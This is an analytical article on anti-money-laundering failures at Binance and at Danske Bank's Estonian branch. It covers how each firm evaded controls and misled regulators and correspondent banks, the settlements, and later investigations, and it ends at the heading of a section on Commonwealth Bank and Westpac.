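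In the same reply, Binance wrote that if a customer disguised their location, staff would, as a backup, check for US persons by hand during the know-your-customer check. Most users did not have to complete a know-your-customer check at the time, and FinCEN found that the manual control did not exist.

The regulator could easily have found the first statement false by trying to open an account from a US address. In April 2020, a prospective business partner's compliance team did something similar, opening a test account with an Iranian internet connection and street address. The partner then complained to Binance. FinCEN's order does not mention any regulator running such a test, though it covers only what bears on the penalty.

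Binance also set up a separate US exchange, Binance.us, in September 2019. Its operator registered with FinCEN that December, so that Binance appeared to have a compliant US business. Two presentations to senior managers in late 2018 had proposed a US company that would draw regulators' attention and "accept nominal fines in exchange for enforcement forbearance". Managers rejected the idea in a message to the presentations' author, but FinCEN argues that they still followed much of it. The best evidence is a later exchange in which the chief compliance officer remarked that US regulators could now go after Binance.us for the main platform's past conduct, and the chief financial officer replied that this was "one of the purposes" of having it.

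For much of the period, Binance.us had to ask Binance staff in China for important data about its own operations, even when it needed the data to answer US regulators. A firm can hardly meet a reporting duty if an affiliate in another country controls its records.

### Protecting the largest customers

Binance gave its highest-volume customers lower fees and a dedicated VIP team. High-volume US customers at times brought in roughly 15 to 20% of its transaction fees, and in October 2020 a single US customer accounted for 12% of all trading on the platform. Removing US customers would therefore have been expensive, whereas a typical person with an anonymous account contributed very little revenue.

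As Binance prepared its 2019 restrictions on US customers, senior managers met to discuss how to keep the most valuable ones, starting with the 22 most active. Staff helped these customers appear foreign by getting them to submit new identity documents for offshore companies and disguise where they were connecting from. Changpeng Zhao, the founder and chief executive, received updates on the work. In December 2020, a member of the VIP team wrote that Binance would not restrict its top 100 users, even after emailing them about the restrictions.

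One of these customers, which FinCEN calls Customer A, belonged to a well-known US trading firm and opened its account in January 2018 with documents that plainly identified it as American. In October 2020 a Binance employee asked the chief compliance officer to exempt it from the rules on US ownership. The officer replied that the case US authorities had just brought against BitMEX, another exchange, had made management more cautious. He asked whether the business team still wanted to go ahead, and approved the exemption the same day. Binance removed the customer only as part of its settlement with FinCEN. The know-your-customer check had worked, since Binance held the right information from the start, but neither that information nor the BitMEX case prevented the exemption.

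In 2022 Binance changed its definition of a US user because the old one would have forced it to remove important customers. It removed some users under the new definition but never fully applied that one either.

Staff also changed the internal figures. From January 2020, the finance department's reports showed how many users were in each country, including a substantial share in the United States. Late that year, a senior manager had staff relabel US users' country as unknown and limit who could see their details. The next month's report no longer listed the United States and showed about the same proportion of users with an unknown country, so comparing the two reports would have revealed the change.

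Attempts to avoid leaving evidence were not very successful. In October 2020 Zhao asked an employee in a chat to warn a US trading firm about its connection and added, "Don't leave anything in writing". Investigators later read the chat. Much of FinCEN's evidence on what managers knew comes from such messages, which Binance's staff wrote without a legal duty in mind and which proved more reliable than the company's official statements.

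### Warnings from contractors and demands on the police

Binance hired its first blockchain analytics company in August 2018. A blockchain is a shared public ledger of cryptocurrency transfers, and these companies work out which addresses on it belong to an exchange, a thief or a criminal market. That same month, a contractor warned Binance's chief compliance officer that a hacking group with more than $130 million in stolen funds seemed to be cashing out through the exchange. Binance received later warnings in April 2019, about transactions linked to Hamas, and in July 2020, about accounts linked to Hamas and the Islamic State.

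Detection therefore worked reasonably well, at least in the cases the contractors noticed, but Binance responded badly to the warnings. The chief compliance officer described the July 2020 warning as "extremely dangerous for our company". He told staff to find out whether the customer was a VIP and, if so, to close the account but let the customer take his money. After the Hamas warning, he tried to influence how the contractor reported on Binance. The contractor depended on Binance for fees, much as Binance depended on its large customers.

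Binance had no formal policy for answering law enforcement requests until 2020. The policy it then adopted required US agents to sign an indemnity before they could get data, promising to cover any legal costs, fines or losses that Binance suffered as a result. FinCEN treated this condition as an improper restriction on access to information that the law required Binance to provide. Binance kept the policy until at least August 2021. In one ransomware case, when police told Binance about a victim, it took steps to protect the victim but wanted an indemnity before giving the police any information.

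In 2019 Binance had also created a procedure for telling VIP customers that the police were asking about them. It warned staff never to tell a customer outright to run or withdraw money, because Binance could be sued, and recommended a "strong hint" instead.

In Binance's favor, FinCEN writes that the company routinely worked with law enforcement on ransomware once notified, and helped Israeli authorities with numerous seizures of funds linked to Hamas. But police can ask for help only with crimes they already know about. Suspicious activity reports are valuable largely because investigators learn from them about people they were not yet looking for.

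### An independent test of 31 accounts

Binance arranged the first independent test of its compliance program in March 2020, nearly three years after opening. The testers examined 31 accounts, belonging to 25 individuals and 6 companies. Binance had rated only one of the companies as high-risk.

A larger sample would not have fixed the test. The testers considered only customers who had passed a know-your-customer check, which excluded everyone with an anonymous account. They considered only accounts involving ordinary currency, although most of Binance's business had begun with trades between cryptocurrencies. They did not examine any transactions, so they could not have discovered that Binance was failing to report suspicious ones. They also did not test whether the location controls worked.

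A tester with broad access could have found Binance's central failure in minutes by asking how many suspicious activity reports it had ever filed. The answer was zero, which is implausible for a large exchange, and a tester could see that without assessing individual customers.

Other parts of Binance's anti-money-laundering program were also weak. Its written rules banned relationships with unlicensed online casinos, but it exchanged over $1 billion with gambling services and online casinos. It began anti-money-laundering training in June 2019 and gave it only to selected staff. Its first chief compliance officer, hired in April 2018, knew little about anti-money-laundering and had almost no experience running a program. He also took part in the effort to hide US customers.

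### How FinCEN counted the missing reports

FinCEN says its investigation was "proactive" and did not begin with an examination, a tip from law enforcement or a disclosure by Binance. Registration brings a money services business to examiners' attention, so an unregistered firm can go a long time without an examination. Still, at least one US authority had contacted Binance by mid-2018, when Binance said it had no business operations in that authority's jurisdiction.

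Investigators could reconstruct much of what Binance had failed to report because blockchains are public. They found over 15,000 direct transactions, worth more than $250 million, between Binance customers and Hydra, a Russian online market for drugs and stolen data. At least 25 customers each received over $1 million from Hydra. Investigators also linked Binance to payments from at least 24 strains of ransomware, to more than 200 bitcoin transactions with wallets associated with al-Qaeda, and to over a thousand transactions with wallets associated with child sexual exploitation. The transactions in each of the last two groups totaled only hundreds of thousands of dollars, so dollar totals are a poor guide to how much a missing report mattered.

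Someone investigating a bank needs the bank's own ledger to find the payments it missed, but a cryptocurrency investigator can look at the blockchain, which the exchange does not control. The blockchain is an incomplete record, because trades between two customers of the same exchange may appear only in the exchange's own books. FinCEN relied on Binance's estimates for some of this activity, including over 1 million transactions between US users and people connecting from Iran, worth more than $500 million, between June 2017 and September 2021. Some cryptocurrencies, such as monero, also conceal the sender and the amount. Binance processed almost twice as much monero as the next-largest exchange offering it.

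The blockchain does not record customers' names. Investigators could show that a Binance account had received money from Hydra, but they needed Binance to identify the account holder, and for years Binance often did not know who that was.

### How the settlement came to $4.3 billion

On November 21, 2023, Binance pleaded guilty to criminal charges and settled with FinCEN, OFAC (the Treasury's sanctions office) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets. It agreed to pay about $4.316 billion in total. FinCEN called the settlement the largest in the Treasury's history.

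| Agency | Amount announced |
|---|---|
| Justice Department | $4.316 billion |
| FinCEN | $3.4 billion |
| CFTC | $2.7 billion |
| OFAC | $0.969 billion |

The Justice Department's fine of about $1.805 billion and forfeiture of about $2.511 billion add up to the full amount Binance agreed to pay. The amounts announced by the other agencies overlap with that total through credits, so adding all the announcements together gives about $11.4 billion, over two and a half times what Binance agreed to pay.

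FinCEN imposed a penalty of $3.4 billion on Binance and credited $2.47 billion that Binance was paying to the Justice Department and the CFTC. It suspended another $150 million, which Binance must pay only if it fails to make the required repairs. That left $780 million for Binance to pay the Treasury. TD Bank's FinCEN penalty was $1.3 billion, of which it paid FinCEN $757 million after credits, so comparing the two full penalties exaggerates the difference in what FinCEN collected.

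Most of FinCEN's penalty must rest on the missing reports. The maximum penalty for failing to register was $9,966 a day, or about $20 million for the whole period. The maximum for lacking an effective program was $67,544 a day, or about $143 million. The maximum for each missing report was at least $67,544, so 100,000 missing reports would allow a penalty of more than $6.7 billion. This calculation is rough because one report can cover several transactions, but it suggests that a reporting duty with a penalty for every omission can support a far larger fine than a general duty to run a good program.

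It is much less certain that the $4.3 billion Binance paid exceeded what it gained by breaking the law. *Binance money laundering scandal explained* (Hetler and Heaton, 2025) reports that Zhao wanted Binance to be the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. FinCEN argues that anonymous accounts helped it get there by attracting customers quickly, and that its daily trading volume reached about five times that of its nearest competitor. FinCEN does not estimate how much of that lead came from breaking the law, and Binance kept the lead after paying.

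### Two monitors, a lookback and a pardon

The settlement placed Binance under two independent monitors, one for three years under the plea agreement and one for five years under FinCEN's order. Binance proposes at least three candidates for FinCEN's monitor and pays the one that FinCEN chooses, but it may not employ or contract with the monitor's firm until two years after the work ends. This should make the monitor less dependent on the company than its earlier contractors were. FinCEN can end the monitorship early or extend it by up to a year.

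An outside consultant must also carry out a lookback covering 2018 through 2022. The consultant's report was due by May 2025, and Binance then had 90 days to file the missing suspicious activity reports, which it could extend by 60 days. The lookback leaves out the first months of trading in 2017 and the last seven months covered by FinCEN's findings. Each year, Binance must also confirm that neither its 35 most lucrative users nor any others FinCEN identifies are US customers.

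Under the order, a second consultant reviews the compliance program and must examine whether the chief executive's office, the VIP team or other business staff can still override decisions about removing customers. This is a good requirement because the earlier failures often came from business staff overruling a check that had produced the right answer. FinCEN wrote that by the time of the settlement, Binance had shown an "improved commitment" to compliance and had put substantial resources into it. FinCEN gave this limited weight because Binance had made the biggest changes only after investigators arrived.

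On the same day as the company, Zhao pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering program. He resigned as chief executive and agreed to pay a $50 million fine. Prosecutors wanted three years in prison, but a federal judge sentenced him to four months in April 2024. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025. The pardon covered only Zhao, so the company's plea and its obligations to FinCEN remained.

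### Iran-linked money under supervision

In February 2026 journalists reported that Binance had dismissed internal investigators who had found between $1 billion and $1.7 billion in money flows linked to Iran. Binance denied the allegations and sued The Wall Street Journal over its coverage.

If the reports are accurate, Binance had become better at detecting suspicious money since 2020, because it now employed investigators who could find such flows and wrote them up. The failure would then be in how managers handled the findings, as it was when contractors warned the chief compliance officer. If Binance is right, the investigators left for other reasons and the episode reveals little about its controls. Outsiders have no good way to tell which account is right without the personnel files and the investigators' work. It is also unclear whether the monitors knew about the flows before the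 journalists did.

Senate Democrats led by Adam Schiff pressed the Treasury and the Justice Department for updates on their oversight of Binance, according to Law360's *Dems Press Treasury, DOJ On Binance Sanctions Compliance*. They cited the reports about Iran and others about Binance's ties to members of the Trump administration.

In September 2026, the Justice Department said that companies had used Binance to send $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency to Iran (Bonk, 2026, *DOJ says companies used Binance to funnel $1.5 billion in crypto*). That sum falls within the range in the February reports, but this alone does not establish that both describe the same transactions or that Binance mistreated its investigators. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan also asked a court to let them seize $61 million held at Binance. They claim that the money came from black-market sales of Iranian oil and that its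 owners laundered it through the exchange, according to FintecDaily's *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款* (2026). The forfeiture complaint does not accuse Binance of wrongdoing.

The same prosecutors are separately investigating whether Binance broke sanctions law by failing to stop certain transactions. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance under US investigation for alleged Iran sanctions violations* also covers this inquiry. On October 9, Tysen Duva, who heads the Justice Department's criminal division, confirmed to Bloomberg that the department was also reviewing whether Binance had complied with its 2023 settlement. He gave no details and did not say that Binance had broken the agreement. FintecDaily reports that neither Binance nor its employees faced accusations of wrongdoing at that point, and that the inquiry could end without charges. Binance said it was continuing to strengthen its controls and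 would cooperate with law enforcement.

Under the 2023 order, FinCEN alone decides whether Binance has failed to comply. If it finds a breach, it can demand the suspended $150 million within ten days, cancel the releases it gave and seek maximum penalties for the original violations. Binance has agreed not to contest the facts in the order if that happens, so any case FinCEN chose to bring would be much easier than the first.

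## Danske Bank: suspicious money through the Estonian branch

Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark, acquired a small Estonian bank in 2007 as part of a larger purchase. By the end of 2015, about €200 billion had passed through it for customers based mostly outside Estonia, and its staff often did not know who really owned the money. Supervisors warned Danske about this business in 2007, but Danske did not close it until January 2016. In December 2022, Danske settled with American and Danish authorities for about $2.06 billion.

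Most of the public evidence comes from two documents. The first is the *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank’s Estonian branch* (2018) by Bruun & Hjejle, a Danish law firm that the bank hired. The firm reviewed over 12,000 documents and had access to more than eight million emails and other files. It also advised Danske on other matters, so it did not call its investigation impartial or fully independent. The second is the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which Danske accepted when it pleaded guilty in the United States. The two agree on most events, but the prosecutors are harsher about headquarters and say much more about what the bank told its American partners.

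### A small branch with very profitable customers

Danske bought Sampo Bank of Finland for just over €4 billion. Sampo owned a bank in Estonia whose predecessor had courted Russian customers since the 1990s and opened an office in Moscow. Danske turned this subsidiary into a branch in 2008. A separate group of employees served its foreign customers, who became known as the Non-Resident Portfolio. The portfolio had between 3,000 and 4,000 customers at any time and about 10,000 over the nine years. Most customers were companies, and the most common places of registration or residence were Russia, the United Kingdom and the British Virgin Islands.

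These customers wanted payments and currency exchange, and hardly any of them borrowed. The branch therefore took little credit risk and needed little capital, so the business looked excellent by the usual measures. In 2013 the portfolio included only 2 to 4% of the branch's customers but produced 99% of the branch's profits before credit losses. It also held 44% of all foreigners' deposits in Estonian banks.

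The branch held only about 0.5% of Danske's assets. Bruun & Hjejle estimated that the bank earned about 1.5 billion Danish kroner in gross income directly from its non-resident customers over nine years. That is roughly €200 million, or 0.1% of the money that passed through. Most presentations to senior managers about the branch contained little or no information about the non-resident portfolio.

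The branch attracted customers by asking few questions. According to the Department of Justice, employees opened accounts for companies they knew were shells and sometimes created shell companies themselves for a "consulting fee". Representatives in Russia could open accounts without sending the paperwork to Estonia. Some customers were unregulated intermediaries, much like the brokers on Binance, that moved money for their own clients, whom the branch could not identify.

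In October 2013 branch staff wrote a memo on how ten intermediaries could use Russian government bonds to get their clients' money out of Russia. A draft warned that the method "could be used for money-laundering", but a member of the branch's management had those words taken out.

### A separate computer system

In August 2008 Danske dropped a plan to move its Baltic banks onto the computer system it used elsewhere, because it considered the move too expensive and too demanding of staff. The minutes of the executive board, the bank's top managers, record that it was therefore "important that we make an extra effort in the compliance area".

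The decision left the branch outside the group's customer database and transaction monitoring. Staff in Copenhagen could not examine an Estonian customer as they could a Danish one, and many of the files were in Estonian or Russian. The branch's own monitoring was mostly manual and, unlike TD Bank's, had no automatic system. Account managers checked their own customers' payments, but auditors later found that each manager had so many customers that doing this effectively was "in fact impossible". The branch did not screen incoming payments against sanctions lists.

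Headquarters knew about part of this. After a visit in May 2012, its compliance staff wrote that the branch did not screen incoming payments and that this "might be one of the focus areas going forward". Reports about 2013 to the executive board, the audit committee and the board of directors contained similar statements. The 2012 report nevertheless rated almost every area of the branch green, the best of three ratings.

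Headquarters could not check for itself, so it relied on what the branch told it and on internal audits that branch employees carried out almost entirely on their own. In November 2012 internal audit gave the branch's anti-money-laundering work the best of four ratings and made no recommendations. A Danske compliance employee later described "green audit reports all the time" until an auditor from headquarters arrived.

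### Supervisors' letters and the bank's replies

Estonia's financial supervisor, Finantsinspektsioon, inspected the bank in spring 2007. It found that the written rules were mostly adequate but staff did not properly examine non-resident customers' activity, and it ordered changes. That June, the Russian central bank wrote to the Danish supervisor that the Estonian bank's clients were making doubtful transactions worth "billions of rubles monthly", possibly connected with tax evasion or money laundering.

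When the Danish supervisor asked Danske to comment, the bank replied on August 27 that the Estonian inspectors had found it complied with the rules and had made no "material observations". Bruun & Hjejle write that the opposite would have been more accurate. The branch did not send headquarters an English summary of the inspection report until September 20, so headquarters may have described the report without reading it.

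The number of suspicious activity reports also misled managers. In March 2010 the executive board discussed the branch's 30% "market share" of such reports in Estonia. Someone at the meeting explained that Danske had higher standards than other Estonian banks. A high count could equally mean that the branch had worse customers, and later figures support that reading. From 2007 on, the branch reported 653 customers in the portfolio, while the Estonian police unit that receives the reports made its own inquiries about 1,007. The portfolio accounted for 13% of the branch's reports but 30% of the unit's inquiries.

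The Estonian supervisor inspected the branch again in 2009 and was less critical, and Danske used that result as reassurance for years. But in early 2012 the Estonian supervisor told the Danish supervisor that the branch's concentration of customers from risky countries "is not accidental". When headquarters asked for an explanation, branch managers wrote a memo describing an automatic monitoring system and a committee that approved new customers. The system did not exist and the committee existed mainly on paper, but the head of compliance repeated many of the memo's claims to the Danish supervisor without checking them.

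The Danish supervisor had its own reason to worry when it asked again in April 2013, because six months earlier it had written to the US Federal Reserve in support of Danske's plan to open a branch in New York. The Estonian branch arranged a meeting with the head of the Estonian supervisor and wrote in the minutes that the supervisor accepted the branch's rules. The supervisor added that the branch's appetite for risk "looks above the average". Headquarters passed the minutes to the Danish supervisor, and Bruun & Hjejle conclude that it relied too heavily on them. Danske was also breaking the law at the time by not having an anti-money-laundering officer. The previous one had retired at the end of 2012, and Danske did not appoint another until November 2013.

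### What Danske told its American banks

A foreign bank usually needs an account at an American bank to send dollars. The American bank, called a correspondent, clears the payments and must monitor them under the Bank Secrecy Act. It has no direct relationship with the foreign bank's customers, so it asks the foreign bank about its controls and particular payments. Between 2007 and 2016, the Estonian branch moved about $160 billion for the portfolio through three American banks, which the Department of Justice does not name.

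Staff from one of them, U.S. Bank 1, visited the branch in September 2008. Branch employees said, truthfully, that they monitored payments by hand. They also said that when the American bank queried a customer, they advised the customer to divide its business among two or three companies to avoid further attention. The American bank objected. In November, executives from headquarters said that the American bank had misunderstood, that dividing up a business made the business more transparent, and that the group's monitoring software would reach Estonia by the end of 2009. Danske had abandoned the move to its central system three months earlier.

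The branch often stopped doing business with a company but kept its owner as a customer. In February 2012, U.S. Bank 1 told the branch to stop sending payments for a shell company that news reports had linked to money laundering. A relationship manager replied that the company no longer had an account. This was true, but the company had closed the account itself, and its owner still banked at the branch through three other shell companies. An employee of U.S. Bank 1 who discovered this practice began to demand written confirmation that the owner no longer banked there either.

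By the summer of 2013, U.S. Bank 1 wanted to end the relationship. Danske's chief risk officer preferred that Danske request the closure itself, to avoid "the ignominy of their telling us". On August 1, the two banks agreed to close the account within 90 days. The branch had moved $34 billion through the account between 2011 and 2013.

U.S. Bank 1 was slow as well. It had known since 2008 that the monitoring was manual, yet for five years it seems to have accepted that an automatic system was coming or had arrived, without asking to see it work. One of its executives later told investigators that he would have moved to end the relationship at once if he had known the truth. The bank rated the branch as high-risk, and its executive told Danske that the portfolio's payments were causing a lot of suspicious activity reporting. FinCEN was therefore probably receiving reports on this money by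 2013, but neither the prosecutors nor Bruun & Hjejle describes what anyone did with them.

Danske then asked U.S. Bank 3 to clear the branch's dollar transactions. It said it wanted to use fewer providers and did not mention U.S. Bank 1's concerns. U.S. Bank 3 wanted confirmation that the branch met Danish standards. A Danske employee warned colleagues that Danske could not confirm this because the branch lacked proper monitoring. The head of compliance assured them that the branch did meet the standards, though he noted in the same email that it did not screen incoming payments for sanctions. He reasoned that U.S. Bank 3's own screening would stop what the branch let through.

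The head of anti-money-laundering at the branch filled in U.S. Bank 3's forms. He wrote that the branch had no high-risk customers and monitored some transactions automatically, both of which were false. U.S. Bank 3, in effect relying on the branch's controls, opened the account in October 2013 and processed about $3.8 billion for the portfolio before it closed. Danske's head of compliance was in effect relying on U.S. Bank 3's controls.

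Branch managers were deceiving headquarters too. In July 2013, as headquarters began reviewing the portfolio, the managers discussed how to "camouflage" it. One wrote that what mattered was "how we look in this case, not how it really is".

### Howard Wilkinson's emails

On December 27, 2013, Howard Wilkinson, a senior employee of the branch who ran Danske's trading business in the Baltic countries, sent four people at headquarters an email titled "Whistleblowing disclosure – knowingly dealing with criminals in Estonia Branch". The official accounts don't name him, but the press identified him in 2018.

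Wilkinson's first email concerned a British partnership that had filed false accounts with Companies House, the UK's public company register. He wrote that when he raised this inside the branch, an employee helped the customer file corrected accounts, which were also false. The branch had since decided to close the bank accounts of the partnership and related companies. Wilkinson wrote that the owners apparently included members of the Putin family and the FSB, Russia's security service. Bruun & Hjejle repeat this allegation without confirming it.

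He reported more customers in January, March and April 2014, including some Danish partnerships. According to the Department of Justice, several of the British entities he identified had moved millions of dollars through the branch while telling Companies House that they had no income or assets. The Companies House register is public, so anyone at the branch could have compared the filings with the payments. Years later, Danske's investigators reviewed the customers and classed about 1,700 as suspicious mainly because their published revenue did not match their payments. They also found 53 Danish partnerships that shared seven addresses in Copenhagen, and considered all of them suspicious.

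Danske sent internal auditors from outside the branch, and within a few days they confirmed that some customers were shell companies with false or inadequate files. One auditor described a "fire raging". A branch employee told three auditors that the files omitted customers' real owners because naming them could cause trouble if the Russian authorities asked for information. In April 2014 an outside consultancy identified 17 weaknesses in the branch's controls, all critical or significant, and said the worst gaps were larger than it had seen at other banks in the region.

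### How the findings became less alarming

Danske set up a working group in February 2014 with a reasonable plan. The bank would take no new offshore customers, close all business with intermediaries, get an outside opinion on its controls, consider action against staff and decide whether to tell a regulator. The group later heard that the business with intermediaries had closed, but some intermediaries were still making payments. The group also discussed disciplining staff but took no action against them.

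Danske did not report to the authorities either. Headquarters compliance staff argued that they did "not yet have any suspicion of money laundering". A Danske lawyer in London thought at first that the bank should tell British law enforcement, but the head of compliance told other executives that the lawyer had said this was unnecessary. By late April, colleagues were citing the lawyer's supposed advice as a reason not to report to anyone. The Danish supervisor learned in January 2015 that the bank's earlier answers had been wrong, but Danske did not disclose Wilkinson's allegations until the supervisor asked for information at the end of 2017.

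In May 2014 the bank hired an investigations firm and then canceled the contract because two executives feared more "drama". Instead, its lawyers gave the compliance department a list of Wilkinson's allegations that was supposed to be complete but left out the Danish partnerships and collusion by employees. Compliance staff counted five allegations as verified, two as still under review and seven as wholly or partly unverified, and proposed little further work on those seven. In October the executive board and the audit committee read that the allegations had "all been investigated".

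The Estonian supervisor's findings were toned down in the same way. The supervisor inspected the branch again in mid-2014 and sent a draft report that September. The branch agreed with one of its observations, partly agreed with six and rejected 28. A compliance employee at headquarters called the summary "brutal to say the least" and wanted the chief executive to know about it. The executive board received only a brief description and was told there was "no cause for panic". The audit committee read about "rather harsh language". The board of directors, which oversees the managers, heard nothing about the report at its October meeting. None of the three bodies received the report itself, although some executives did.

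Managers made this easier by repeatedly excusing the branch, pointing out that the criticism concerned the situation up to the end of 2013 and that the branch had since improved its procedures. But the customers were still moving money through it.

### Two years to close the portfolio

The chief executive's first reaction to the audit, in February 2014, was that Danske should consider stopping new business at once and winding down the rest. In June he told the board of directors that speeding up an exit from the Baltic countries would be unwise because it could reduce the price of a sale. Another executive recalled him saying that there was "a lot of money" in the portfolio. The board asked for more analysis of its options.

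The branch meanwhile reviewed its corporate customers one by one. By January 2015 it had ended relationships with 853 of the 3,743 customers in the portfolio a year before. A new policy required customers to have a legitimate business reason to bank in the region, but by then the branch had marked only 508 of the remaining 2,890 for removal under that policy.

Losing access to dollars finally changed this. In July 2015 the correspondent that cleared most of the branch's dollar payments said it had found payments it was not comfortable with. Danske sent it a list of 30 large customers, and it looked at ten. It was uneasy about four and about the business partners of another five, and only one was "okay". The correspondent stopped clearing for the portfolio, and the branch, also under pressure from the Estonian supervisor, sent termination notices to most of the remaining customers.

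Danske continued to mislead U.S. Bank 3 during this period. In December 2014 U.S. Bank 3 asked about recent audits and inspections, on the same day a senior compliance official in Copenhagen received the Estonian supervisor's final report. Branch staff drafted a frank answer. The official rewrote it to suggest the problems were small and solved, and left out the inspection. In May 2015 U.S. Bank 3 told Danske not to send it payments for shell companies. Danske did not act for three months, then sent it more than $200 million of the portfolio's payments that another American bank had refused to handle.

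Danske closed the portfolio in January 2016. About $40 billion, a quarter of the dollars Danske moved for these customers, went through American banks from 2014 onward, after Wilkinson's first email. Danske later admitted it had "reacted too late and too slowly".

### Why €200 billion is not a measure of laundering

The €200 billion is the total flow of money, although news reports often present it as the amount laundered. Bruun & Hjejle counted all money that came to these customers from outside and then left the branch, whatever its purpose. They excluded transfers between customers in the portfolio to avoid counting the same money twice. They converted other currencies at historical exchange rates, so the total is approximate.

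The investigation covered about 15,000 customers with some link abroad, including the 10,000 in the portfolio. The investigators scored each customer on warning signs and examined those with the worst scores first. By September 2018 they had examined about 6,200 and judged nearly all of them suspicious.

| Main reason for suspicion | Customers (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Shared an address or other details with suspicious customers | 3,500 |
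| Payments did not match published revenue | 1,700 |
| Public link to a known laundering scheme | 500 |
| Other suspicious features or behavior | 450 |
| Payments to or from suspicious parties at other banks | 50 |

That rate cannot be assumed to hold for the other 8,800 customers, because the investigators chose the riskiest customers first. The test was also easy to meet. A customer counted as suspicious if the investigators had a suspicion they could not disprove, and for more than half of these customers the main reason was a shared address or something similar. This is the right standard for deciding whether to file a report, but meeting it does not establish a crime.

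The investigators did not go through the customers' transactions one at a time, and a suspicious customer may have made many ordinary payments. Bruun & Hjejle expected that "a large part" of the flow was suspicious but gave no figure. Proving laundering requires showing that the money came from a crime, but a bank in the middle of a chain of payments normally sees only the sender before it and the recipient after it.

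Some of the money was almost certainly criminal. The investigators found 177 customers with possible links to the "Russian Laundromat", a scheme that journalists had exposed, and 75 with possible links to a similar scheme from Azerbaijan. In its guilty plea, Danske admitted that it had processed billions of dollars associated with money laundering and other crimes. The total amount of criminal money therefore lies between several billion dollars and most of the €200 billion.

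The investigators could do this work because the branch's separate system still held data on 87 million payments over ten years. They loaded all of it into one searchable database. The branch had kept good payment records even though its records of who owned its customers were poor.

### Two supervisors and one branch

Danske's Estonian branch was legally part of the parent bank, so Denmark and Estonia split responsibility for supervising it. The Danish supervisor oversaw Danske's management and the soundness of the whole bank, and the Estonian supervisor checked whether the branch obeyed Estonian anti-money-laundering law. A foreign subsidiary, by contrast, is a separate company supervised by the country where it operates.

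Each supervisor could see only part of the problem. The Estonian supervisor could inspect customer files in Tallinn and give orders to the branch, but the executives who decided how much to spend on the branch's systems were in Copenhagen. The Danish supervisor could question those executives but depended on others for facts about Estonia. The Danish FSA says in its own account of the case that Danske's head of legal and its chief auditor told it in 2007 that there were no problems in Estonia. The FSA passed this on to the Estonian supervisor and was reassured because the Estonians had just carried out an inspection.

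Each country has since emphasized its own efforts. Eesti Pank, the Estonian central bank, lists five years between 2007 and 2014 in which the Estonian supervisor informed the Danes of its findings, in *Exceptional release of cross-border payments made by banks in Estonia*. Kilvar Kessler, chairman of the supervisor, Finantsinspektsioon, said in its *The internal report of Danske is clear evidence* (2018) that Bruun & Hjejle's report confirmed the results of the supervisor's inspections. The Estonian supervisor has the better record, since it found the main problem in 2007 and eventually forced changes. But its milder report in 2009 helped Danske reassure others, and eight years passed between its first order and the closure.

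The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that coordinates national bank supervisors, investigated the Danish and Estonian supervisors, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *EBA examines Danish and Estonian AML supervision of Danske Bank*. In April 2019 the EBA's board of supervisors rejected a proposal to find that the two had breached EU law. The board's voting members are the heads of the national supervisors, so the two agencies' peers made the decision, which makes it weak evidence that the supervision was adequate.

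### The 2022 settlements

Danske pleaded guilty in December 2022 to one count of conspiracy to commit bank fraud. It had deceived American banks about the branch's customers and controls so that they would open accounts for it and keep them open. American prosecutors did not charge Danske with failing to file reports with FinCEN. WilmerHale (2023), a law firm, points out that Danske had no branch or banking subsidiary in the United States at the time. Money Laundering News' *Factual Statement Is a Tale of Whistleblowing, High-Risk Customers* (2023) presumes that prosecutors chose fraud because they doubted whether the Bank Secrecy Act covered what Danske did in Estonia.

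In the Danish case, the National Special Crime Unit (2022) charged Danske under banking and money-laundering law with lacking effective control procedures before the end of 2017. The third settlement was with the SEC (2022), the American securities regulator, which accused the bank of telling investors that it met its legal obligations and managed its money-laundering risks when it knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that this was untrue.

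As with TD Bank and Binance, the announced amounts overlap.

| Authority | Amount announced | Contribution to the total after credits |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Justice | $2,060.0 million | $1,209.1 million |
| Danish prosecutors | $672.3 million | $672.3 million |
| SEC | $413 million | $178.6 million |
| Total | $3,145.3 million | $2,060.0 million |

The Danish amount is made up of a fine, which VIXIO reported as 3.5 billion kroner, and a confiscation of profits. Willkie (2022), another law firm, gives the combined figure in dollars. The Department of Justice credited the Danish amount and the SEC's civil penalty toward its own forfeiture. The rest of the SEC's $413 million was repayment of profits, which the SEC counted as covered by Danske's payments to the other authorities.

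In total, Danske paid roughly ten times the gross income it received directly from its non-resident customers, so the business clearly lost the bank money in the end. The same is less certain for Binance. But Danske paid seven years after the portfolio closed, when most of the executives involved had already left.

According to the Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks*, Danske received full credit for its cooperation and corrective measures, though it had not disclosed its conduct voluntarily and promptly. It had translated evidence, made foreign witnesses available and handed over the results of its own investigation. Prosecutors also considered that the Danish authorities had imposed an independent expert on the bank. The United States later gave Estonia $50 million of the forfeited money for its help. The Treasury's sanctions office had ended a separate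 investigation in December 2020 without taking action, according to Willkie's *OFAC takes no action against Danske Bank* (2020).

### The outcome for individuals and the end of probation

Bruun & Hjejle found that some employees in Estonia and Copenhagen had breached their legal duties to the bank. Most had already left, and the firm did not publish its assessments of them. It judged 42 employees and agents of the branch suspicious, and Danske reported eight former employees to the Estonian police.

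The firm cleared the chief executive, the chairman and the board of directors of breaching their legal duties to the bank. They had asked it to publish these assessments. The chief executive, Thomas Borgen, had been responsible for the Baltic business from 2009 to 2012. He resigned when the report came out, saying that he had met his legal obligations but bore responsibility as head of the bank (his statement is in WealthBriefing's *Danske Bank's CEO resigns as bank publishes report on Estonian portfolio*). Danish prosecutors charged him in 2019 and dropped the case in 2021.

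The Estonian supervisor ordered Danske to close the branch, which it did in 2019. In January 2023 an American court sentenced the bank to three years' probation, starting from the date of its plea. The probation ended in December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Danske Bank Says DoJ Probation Over Estonia Scandal Has Ended*, 2025), almost twelve years after Wilkinson's first email. Danske Bank (2025) said this also completed all formal proceedings with regulators over the portfolio.

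## Commonwealth Bank and Westpac: automatic reports that were not sent on time

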